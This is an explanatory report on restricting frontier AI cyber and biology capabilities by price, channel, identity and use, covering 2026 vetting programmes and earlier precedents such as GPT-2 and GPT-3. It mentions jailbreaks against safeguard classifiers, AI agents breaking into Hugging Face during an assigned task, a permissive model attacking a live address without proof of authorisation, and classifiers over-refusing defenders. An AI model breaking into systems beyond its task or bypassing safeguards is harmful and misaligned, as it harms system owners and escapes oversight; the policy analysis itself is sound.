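# Restricting frontier AI capabilities by use, and whether governance should be in place before release

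## What frontier models can do for attackers and defenders, and how they are released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. As of December 2026, frontier models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and a handful of others. They can write and repair software, analyse documents and data, operate a computer, and work on one problem for hours or days with little supervision. During 2026, the companies that build them began to reserve some of the models' abilities, chiefly in cybersecurity and biology, for users whose work they had checked and approved. Everyone else gets a version that blocks or weakens those abilities.

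### How people reach a model

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Developers of the strongest models therefore keep the weights on their own servers or those of cloud companies under contract. Customers send requests to the servers and get answers back.

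Most people use frontier models through a chat product, meaning a website or an app. Software developers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model, and they pay by the amount of text sent and received. Large organisations often buy the same access from a cloud company they already use. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists all three routes: subscription plans, Anthropic's own API, and resale through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

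Gemma 4, a family of smaller Google models, is open-weight: Google publishes the weights, and developers can download them from sites such as Hugging Face, Kaggle and Ollama, as Firstpost reported. Google Cloud advertises this to governments and companies with sensitive data, who can run the model inside their own systems and under their own control. But Google cannot see what a downloaded copy is doing, switch it off, or remove an ability that turns out to be dangerous. Any restriction that relies on watching or filtering requests therefore works only if the weights have stayed with the developer.

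### The same skill in two trades

A dual-use capability is one that serves both protective and harmful work. The clearest example is finding software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider make it do something its owner never intended, such as handing over a password file. Defenders and attackers both start by reading the code, guessing where it might break, and testing the guess. Their work differs only afterwards, when a defender writes a patch and an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. Even then the overlap is large, because defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and urgent. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which describes Google's scheme for vetted defenders, says that models help people find and fix critical vulnerabilities quickly, but that the same capabilities become an equally powerful threat in the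 wrong hands.

Defenders are already using frontier models to find and fix software flaws. *Daybreak*, OpenAI's page for its defender programme, reports that AI-assisted work on 65 open-source projects has identified 1,885 suspected flaws and led to 661 patches, with 458 patches accepted by the projects' maintainers. Some of the suspected flaws will prove to be false alarms, but the gap between findings and accepted patches matters because an attacker with a comparable model could find any flaws left unfixed. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for approved security work, found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla has since fixed many of them, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

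Some of the evidence about what models can do for attackers comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models on cyber ranges, mock networks for practice attacks. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy, an imitation company network that had been through a security review and contained no deliberate way in. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, which is more than a member of the public can get out of them.

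Riley recounts that in July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a task OpenAI had assigned. The incident is a poor example of misuse because no criminal directed the agents, but it shows that AI agents can break into systems outside a laboratory.

In biology, too, someone who can design a protein that binds tightly to a chosen target in the body may be able to start developing a medicine, but the same skill could help someone make a toxin if the target were different. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, with protein-design software and no human assistance, matched or beat skilled people at this work. Nine of the 14 proteins in the study yielded strong candidates for drug design.

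In another test, more closely related to the danger, Anthropic had several models predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's shell, which some gene therapies use to enter a patient's cells. The test used unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic concluded that this ability is useful for gene therapy and that, in the wrong hands, it could enable the design of dangerous viruses. The test supports the second conclusion less well, because shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, as Anthropic points out, and someone who can predict one trait of a simple virus is still far from being able to design a harmful one.

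### Uplift

How much these capabilities should worry people depends on uplift, the amount a model adds to what a malicious person could do without it. An alarming answer provides little uplift if a search engine returns the same information in a minute. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group without access to the model.

*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials of this kind run by Anthropic. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors.

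These trials tested plans on paper, and there is less evidence from laboratory work. Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and it showed no uplift. The participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. A 2023 experiment similar in design to the planning trials also found no significant difference, and Anthropic attributes the change in results since then to better models. By that reasoning, the null results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far stronger still.

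The risk depends as much on who uses a model as on the model itself. In 2025 Anthropic was concerned that people with a basic scientific education might get further with a model than they could alone. By June 2026 it was also concerned about well-resourced groups, which could use a model to speed up research they already understand. In cybersecurity it worries largely about cost, because Mythos-class models can make attacks "substantially easier and cheaper" and many people stand to make money from attacks.

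### The ordinary safeguards

Companies start with a usage policy, which sets rules that every customer has to follow. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation. It allows the same activity on systems that the user owns, with the owner's permission, or within a bug bounty, an open offer of payment for reported flaws. Whether a request is allowed therefore depends on permission, which the text of the request cannot establish because an attacker can falsely claim that the owner has agreed. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off users, but only once it suspects them of breaking the rules.

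Developers also train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declines a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Users can get around trained refusals with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or staging a request so that the model complies.

For that reason companies add safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block or redirect those they classify as risky. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the large-scale harvesting of a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. This fallback is much better for the user than a refusal.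 On the current Fable 5.2, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. API customers have to configure the fallback themselves.

Anthropic offered outsiders a bounty for defeating these classifiers, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a method that works in all cases. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent such methods completely. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch the people using them before they do much damage.

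A classifier strict enough to stop attackers will also block or redirect some harmless requests, which are called false positives. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious, admitted that they were stricter than ideal, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified interventions as well as false positives, and it averages over many customers who never ask about security or biology. At launch, Fable 5 fell back on most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic has since revised the biology safeguards to reduce false positives substantially.

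Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models refuse defenders' requests at high rates. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), OpenAI tightened its cyber safeguards again in November and warned that they might constrain some vulnerability research and security testing.

Some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together, because each request looks innocent alone, so companies have to keep records to catch them. Anthropic requires traffic on its Mythos-class models to be retained for 30 days by default, including traffic that arrives through cloud resellers. It has promised not to train new models on the data, to log each time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. For customers who cannot let a supplier keep any data, it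 is preparing a system for automated monitoring of data held in the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI also monitors Astra for harmful actions that the model takes without any user wanting them.

### A guide to the names

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has the full set and is open to the public, while Mythos has some of them lifted and is available only to vetted organisations. The first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, went to a limited group of defenders in April 2026 through Project Glasswing and had no public version. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* covers the latest version. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet are separate models, and Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

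OpenAI offers Astra for the hardest projects and Sol, a more economical model, for daily use. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level on the company's own scale. OpenAI says the rating means that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI still released the model broadly, but Fortune (2026) reported shortly before the launch that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced part of its cybersecurity ability. The successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, followed on 17 November. Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

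OpenAI's "Cyber" models are permissive variants, versions that refuse less in one field and are available only to approved users. OpenAI announced the first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, and GPT-6 Cyber, the fourth of the year, in November. GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's model for life sciences research.

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to approved security partners on 30 September and Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders on 28 October, according to Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026). It made Argon generally available on 13 October. Carbon followed on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). Defenders had access to each model 13 days before its general release.

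| Company | Open to the public | For approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-Rosalind |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini models for cybersecurity |

### Two questions

A classifier can use only the text it is given, and in dual-use work a defender and an attacker may send the same text. They differ in who they are, what they intend, and whether they have the system owner's permission. A company that wants to serve defenders but not attackers has to find out some of this before it lifts a safeguard.

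The other question is whether the rules for using a frontier capability must exist before anyone has access to it, or whether companies and governments can work them out as they watch it in use. In April 2026 Anthropic considered no existing safeguard sufficient for a public release of a Mythos-class model, and less than three months later it released one to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed. Google's interval was under two weeks.

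## Restricting access by price, by channel, by identity and by use

A gate is any condition that users must meet before they can use a given capability of a model. A subscription fee and a passport check are both gates, but they keep out different people. Four kinds of gate matter for frontier models: those based on price, channel, identity and use.

| Gate | Condition for getting through | What the company checks |
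|---|---|---|
| Price | The user pays | A payment |
| Channel | The user works through the company's own service and never holds a copy of the model | A login |
| Identity | The user is an accepted person or organisation | Identity documents, business registers, account security |
| Use | The user is doing an approved kind of work, with authority over the systems or materials involved | A stated purpose, evidence for it, and later the requests themselves |

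Use-based restrictions allow access only for stated and approved kinds of work, whatever the user pays. In security, the provider needs to know what the work is, whose systems it touches and who authorised it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists much the same things, plus the user's identity, as what the company must know before it can widen access.

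### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of the thinking behind these restrictions predates the programmes of 2026. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers were wrong to focus on which files to publish, because they could let people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself. This approach, called structured access, lets developers allow some uses and block others.

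The argument for restricting access starts from a problem with partial publication. Publishing only some of a model's files can't limit people to good uses, because anyone who has the files either has too little to run the model or has enough to use it for anything. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, and everyone else couldn't run it at all.

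Shevlane separates use controls, which govern who may use a system and for what, from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop people from getting around the use controls by altering or copying the model. Use controls can be part of the software or part of the procedure for getting access. A developer who does not want a model to diagnose illnesses could strip medical text from its training data, or vet users and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. OpenAI already screened uses of GPT-3 in a similar way, treating some as generally safe, banning others such as spam, and judging sensitive ones case by case.

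*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of openness: fully closed, staged release (making a model available to successively wider groups over time), hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. In this scheme, developers choose separately whether to gate hosted access, API access or downloads. A developer can let anyone use a hosted model, and can try to gate a download, although Solaiman calls that unreliable because recipients can pass the files on. The table therefore lists the channel in its own row.

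Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguished release from access. Release makes a model available, but people also need the money, hardware and skill to use it, and the model has to suit their purpose. For example, anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but they estimated that the graphics processors needed to run it locally cost at least $200,000 in early 2025. The price of hardware therefore restricted access, even though Meta was not the one charging. Easy chat interfaces, by contrast, widen access for everybody, including malicious users with little technical skill.

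### What each gate can and cannot stop

Charging for access keeps out people who cannot or will not pay, including some attackers. Solaiman and colleagues note that the cost of producing a lot of output, or very good output, can deter malicious users. This should work best against schemes that earn very little per message, such as spam, and it works badly against anyone who expects a large payoff. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). An attacker who had the model write ten million tokens would owe $400 plus the cost of the input. A ransomware gang can afford that, but a volunteer who maintains free software may not be able to.

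The main argument for restricting access by use is that ability to pay does not show how risky a customer is. A penetration tester, hired to break into a system by its owner, may have the same budget as a criminal and send the same requests. The tester differs in having the owner's permission, and being able to pay does not show that someone has permission. A higher price therefore changes how many people get access without making them safer as a group, and it may make the group more dangerous if criminals earn more from the model than defenders do. Price is easier to check, however, because a company can confirm a payment in seconds without learning anything about the customer's work, whereas checking use is slow and intrusive, and customers can lie.

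Restricting access by channel keeps the model on the company's servers, so the company keeps control of it, whereas Google loses control of a copy of Gemma once someone downloads it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a downloadable Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under $200 of computing. Hosted models can also be compromised. Toh and Jain also cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service its developer offered to customers.

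On its own, hosting gives no information about why somebody is asking. It matters mainly because the identity and use gates depend on it.

Companies have sometimes restricted access by channel, putting a whole model behind an API and admitting only a small group. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, objects that this also withholds abilities that have no harmful use. It describes an alternative, which is to offer the model widely and check permission only when someone calls on a dual-use capability. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) estimates from data on the use of Anthropic's models that even a crude system, one that demanded verification for every question about pathogens, would slow down only 0.85% of queries. That figure is an average over all users, and a virologist would face the check much more often.

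Identity checks stop a banned user from simply returning with a new email address, and they give investigators somebody to look for after an incident. Wybitul estimates that an ordinary check costs under $2 per user and values it mainly for the audit trail and the deterrent. But proof of identity isn't evidence of what a person will do with the model. Professional credentials are more informative because they also provide evidence about the holder's work. For the riskiest biology, Wybitul suggests a biosafety certificate, which shows that somebody has already judged the holder fit to handle dangerous material.

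Of the four restrictions, only restricting access by use addresses misuse by approved users. It is also the hardest to enforce, because the company has to check a claim about work it mostly cannot see.

### How companies combine them

In practice, programmes combine several of these restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that a subscription does not automatically include access to the model. An organisation must verify itself and describe its research and intended use. After the review, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms, acknowledges the pricing and authorises activation, and the organisation then enables the model for approved users. API access needs a separate approval. Most approved users pay, but OpenAI offers free seats to eligible academic laboratories in the United States.

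Mythos 5.2 similarly has a price per token and requires vetting. It is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, so vetting gives users access to abilities that Fable's safeguards block. Anthropic also sells a fast mode at double the Mythos price, but only through the same trusted access programmes, which vet users and give them capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. The higher price pays for speed and does not change which capabilities are blocked.

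Access can depend on the channel even after a company has approved the user. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is open on Amazon's Bedrock service only to organisations that already have an exemption from Anthropic's data-retention rules, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of automated safety flags that the programme requires by default.

When OpenAI reviews an application for cybersecurity access, it considers identity, risk and intended use, but also how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. This last factor is a judgement about benefit, which fits none of the four kinds of restriction. Two applicants with equally good identification and equally honest plans could get different answers because one of them looks after more important software.

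### One exploit, three levels of access

OpenAI's May 2026 announcement described three levels of access in its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. Ordinary GPT-5.5 had the standard safeguards. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber refused fewer requests from verified defenders. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a permissive variant, was for specialised work such as penetration testing. The announcement included sample answers to two related requests.

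In one case, the user wanted a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw, with written instructions. Defenders use such demonstrations to check that a fix works. With ordinary GPT-5.5, the user got either a notice flagging the chat or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a tool for finding affected versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the demonstration, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to practise on.

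The user then asked the models to run the demonstration against a live system at a named address. This time GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool for the live test, tried it on the local practice server and reported that it had broken in.

Moving from ordinary GPT-5.5 to Trusted Access depends largely on identity, because users must pass vetting as defenders. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the programme as "an identity and trust-based framework". The further step to GPT-5.5-Cyber depends more on use. OpenAI recommends it only where authorised work still runs into refusals, although it also asks for stronger verification. Skill is not the main difference, since OpenAI says that it trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive and did not intend it to be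 significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not mention price when explaining why the versions answer differently, and the channel is much the same because every version runs as a hosted service.

The live-target request, however, gives an address but no evidence of who owns the system or whether the owner has agreed to the test, and GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead anyway. The examples are shortened, and a real customer might have recorded the permitted targets elsewhere, but in the printed exchange the only basis for treating the test as authorised was the account's access level. If OpenAI checks the use, it does so when it approves the customer or afterwards through monitoring, so at the moment of the answer a use-based gate works much like an identity gate.

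OpenAI has since renamed its approved levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with a set of advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue access therefore makes almost no difference for this kind of work, while Red access makes a very large one. The test consisted of the hardest cases, so it understates what Blue does for routine defence. It also measured how often the models complied, not whether OpenAI had approved the right people.

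### Four hard cases

A vetted tester who turns to an unauthorised target has paid, uses the approved service and is who the company thinks they are, so only the restriction on use should stop them. OpenAI's rules prohibit activity that exceeds a user's authorisation, but someone has to notice a breach before the rules can be enforced. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, who attack their own employer's systems as practice, to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The teams confirm this when they apply, before most of the tests exist.

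Monitoring may catch some of these testers. By default, Anthropic's approval covers work on the customer's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure (reporting flaws privately so that they can be repaired), if the customer does this independently and within the rules. Anthropic therefore has a reason to look at a team that names another company's server, but the team may be hunting for a bounty. A testing firm with approval to serve clients is much harder to judge, because it attacks different systems every month and an unfamiliar address looks like a new contract.

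Someone who steals an approved laboratory's account can use the model without passing an identity check themselves. In a similar case, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in April 2026 that a group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview continuously since its release. They had got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

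Companies respond by tying approval to things that are harder to steal than a password. OpenAI now requires individual members of its cybersecurity programme to use a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that those who do not comply drop back to the standard level. API customers of GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from internet addresses on an approved list. These measures do not stop a dishonest employee of the laboratory, who has the key and connects from an approved address. The company can then detect misuse only from the employee's requests, which may look like the laboratory's normal work.

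A hobbyist with no institution who wants to look for flaws in their own router at home has a good purpose and needs nobody else's permission, so a use-based gate should, by definition, let them through. In practice, it depends on the access tier, since each tier has its own permitted work and requirements. Anthropic accepts individuals for Defense Access, the lowest of its three tiers, and OpenAI accepts them for Blue. Both companies close their tiers for developing exploits and testing defences by attack to individual applicants, even though the hobbyist may want to do exactly that to the router. Only organisations and university laboratories can apply for GPT-Rosalind.

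An AI company that requires institutional affiliation is using it as a substitute for evidence about use. The company can look up a registered firm, and the firm has something to lose if it misuses the model. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it restricts access by identity and excludes unaffiliated people whose work would qualify.

When an approved firm builds the model into a product and sells it, the AI developer knows the firm but not the customers now making the requests. OpenAI therefore forbids Daybreak members to resell access or build it into products for outsiders, and directs firms with such plans to a separate partner programme. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use Claude for a client and hand over only finished work that they have reviewed. It also accepts some defensive products, provided that customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output.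 Products in which customers can prompt the model are not yet eligible. This seems the right distinction, because approving a firm is meaningful as long as that firm decides what the model does.

### What a company can see, and what it has to guess

In these cases the company can observe fairly well who the user is, what the user says the work is for, and what the user sends to the model, but it has to infer intent. It could confirm whether an owner has authorised the work, but rarely before each answer.

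OpenAI's February announcement gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". Nothing in the request proves that the code is the user's. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. This is ordinary immunology, but the question could also come from an attacker who has split a plan to help a virus evade the immune system into innocent-looking questions.

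The most serious objection to restricting access by use is that a stated use is very easy to fake. Anthropic prohibits requests with stated malicious intent at every tier, but competent attackers will not state theirs. If a company cannot tell a true purpose from a false one, asking users for their purpose does not restrict access, and the use-based restriction amounts to an identity check followed by monitoring. The GPT-5.5-Cyber example rather supports this, since the model acted on the account's level without any evidence about the target.

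Companies cannot directly observe users' purposes, so they enforce a rule about use through identity checks and monitoring. The objection is right about this, but it does not follow that the rule has no effect.

A customer's stated purpose gives reviewers something to compare its requests with. A request to attack a bank's network is unremarkable from a firm that tests banks but alarming from a team approved to review its own code. Without a declared scope, a reviewer could flag only requests that would be suspicious coming from anybody. The declaration also has legal weight. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, customers warrant that their application is true and must report material changes. A false statement is a material breach of contract. Customers must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone misuses their credentials, without the usual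 limits on their own liability. These terms will not deter a criminal with a shell company, but they give a legitimate firm good reason to keep its staff within the approved work.

The higher tiers require evidence as well as a statement. A small testing firm that applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. An attacker could forge or buy all of that, but it would take far more time and money than typing a false sentence. Wybitul's case for access controls rests on making attackers obtain real credentials instead of relying on clever wording.

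Restricting by use is not the same as restricting by identity, because a verified customer's permissions in these programmes also depend on the work. A company that runs a power grid must still show that it is authorised to test such systems and describe work it cannot do at the tier below before it qualifies for Anthropic's Specialized Access. Approval for cybersecurity leaves the biology safeguards in place. OpenAI's Daybreak permissions are also off by default, so an approved engineer who has not switched them on for a request gets the standard safeguards.

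Toh and Jain propose a rule for classifying AI systems that would also be sensible for users. Under this rule, a developer who offers a powerful system for education does not get the looser rules meant for simple educational systems, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". Applied to users, the rule would allow an unsupported claim about purpose to justify tighter limits but never to remove a safeguard. The upper access tiers already roughly follow this rule. The lower ones rely more on identity checks and the applicant's own description of the work, so the objection is strongest there.

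Wybitul argues that verification can be a strict improvement for honest users if companies require it only for requests they would otherwise refuse, since a user who declines to verify is then no worse off than before. This holds as long as the company doesn't change what it refuses. Once a verification programme exists, however, a company can refuse more requests from the general public and direct the people it turns away to the application form. Under Wybitul's own design, companies refuse ambiguous requests by default, and he accepts that the extra safety burdens legitimate users when they have to verify for answers that used to be freely available.

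Better enforcement also requires monitoring customers more closely. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and these customers are often security teams and laboratories with secrets to protect. Even so, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that the identity and use checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

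## Restricted releases before 2026

In February 2019, seven years before its first trusted access programme, OpenAI declined to publish a language model because people might misuse it. Over the next five years, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind restricted other AI systems on quite different terms. The United States had restricted access to dangerous pathogens since the 1990s, and researchers have estimated the cost of those restrictions.

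| Case | What the restriction covered | Who got through | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Larger versions of a text generator | Selected research partners | Nine months |
| GPT-3 API | Launching an application built on the model | Developers with an approved application | June 2020 to late 2022 |
| Microsoft face and voice services | Recognising faces, imitating voices | Registered customers with an approved use | Since June 2022 |
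| AlphaFold 3 | Code and weights of a biology model | At first nobody outside, later academics | Six months, then looser terms |
| US select agents | Dangerous pathogens and toxins | Approved people in registered laboratories | Since 1996, much stricter from 2001 |

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. It could continue an opening passage for a page or more in fairly convincing prose. It succeeded about half the time on familiar topics, and it sometimes made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

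OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the large version, along with the training code and the data. Researchers got a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

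In May 2019 OpenAI settled on a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. Anyone could download the published versions without stating a purpose. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the unpublished model. Access therefore depended on the date and on who wanted the model, and it depended on use only in that the partners had agreed on research topics.

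The partners' findings were mixed. Researchers at Cornell showed people news articles written by GPT-2 and selected for quality by a person, as a disinformation team would do. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. In a later survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy in real use.

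OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of GPT-2 misuse as of November. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version five times as large. Following OpenAI's example, Hugging Face decided not to release its large model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of theirs. But other developers published larger language models between August and November, so by November the public could get a rough equivalent of the model OpenAI was withholding.

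The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without providing evidence. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the gradual release as practice, arguing that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

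### GPT-3: review by use, and how it ended

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. In June 2020 it offered the model through an API, an early case of structured access. OpenAI gave commercial reasons for this, but also cited safety, because it could adjust access if an application turned out to be harmful.

OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications was the closest early precedent for the use-based restrictions of 2026. Developers could build an application on GPT-3 but could not release it publicly until OpenAI had reviewed it. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the use, how risky it was, who the end users were, and how the developer planned to handle misuse. They also considered how open-ended the application was. A tool that turned any prompt into large amounts of text concerned them more than one that kept to a single topic, limited the length of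 its output, or had a person check the results.

OpenAI's review form asked for a short video of each feature, which had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Developers also gave the maximum length of inputs and outputs and described any filters, monitoring or human review. OpenAI aimed to reply within two business days, but one developer in *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, remembered long delays.

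The volume grew quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) counted more than 300 applications in March 2021, nine months after the launch, and tens of thousands of developers on the platform. OpenAI then dismantled the review in steps, which the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records:

- In March 2021 it added detailed requirements for uses that it judged case by case. It had just clarified that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed.
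- In November 2021 it ended the waiting list, so that developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment at once. OpenAI (2021) kept the review of applications before launch.
- On 25 October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for an answer, as long as they complied with its policies.
- On 9 November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register applications at all, and relied on monitoring instead.

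OpenAI announced the end of pre-launch review to a wider audience in March 2023. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of applications and that its monitoring had improved significantly over the past year. TechCrunch pointed to a further motive, which was that an automated system let OpenAI take on more developers with fewer reviewers while it was under pressure to earn a return on Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment.

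A review by use is only as good as the reviewers' idea of which uses are dangerous. OpenAI's first idea was partly wrong, and it changed with experience. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the cases it met included spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped output length because past influence campaigns had relied on long misleading articles, but a pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on policy violations.

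The review had been slow, but when it ended, honest developers also lost a way to find out before launch whether their products were allowed. One participant in the forum thread worried about spending months on a product and discovering only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules.

Monitoring after the fact can let misuse continue for months. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes AkiraBot, a program that used GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, to write a different advertising message for each website it targeted. It ran for four months before the security firm SentinelOne reported it and OpenAI revoked the account. The old review would have rejected an honest application, since OpenAI listed spam among the uses it would cut off, but it might have approved one that presented the program as a marketing tool.

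OpenAI has since brought back approval by use, but only for exceptions and a few sensitive fields, whereas in 2020 even a recipe app needed review. Under an update announced on 21 October 2026 and effective 20 November, OpenAI may allow a specific partner to do something otherwise prohibited, after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. The permission covers only that partner, that use and those conditions. National security, law enforcement and intelligence work always needs prior approval.

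### Microsoft: face recognition and synthetic voice

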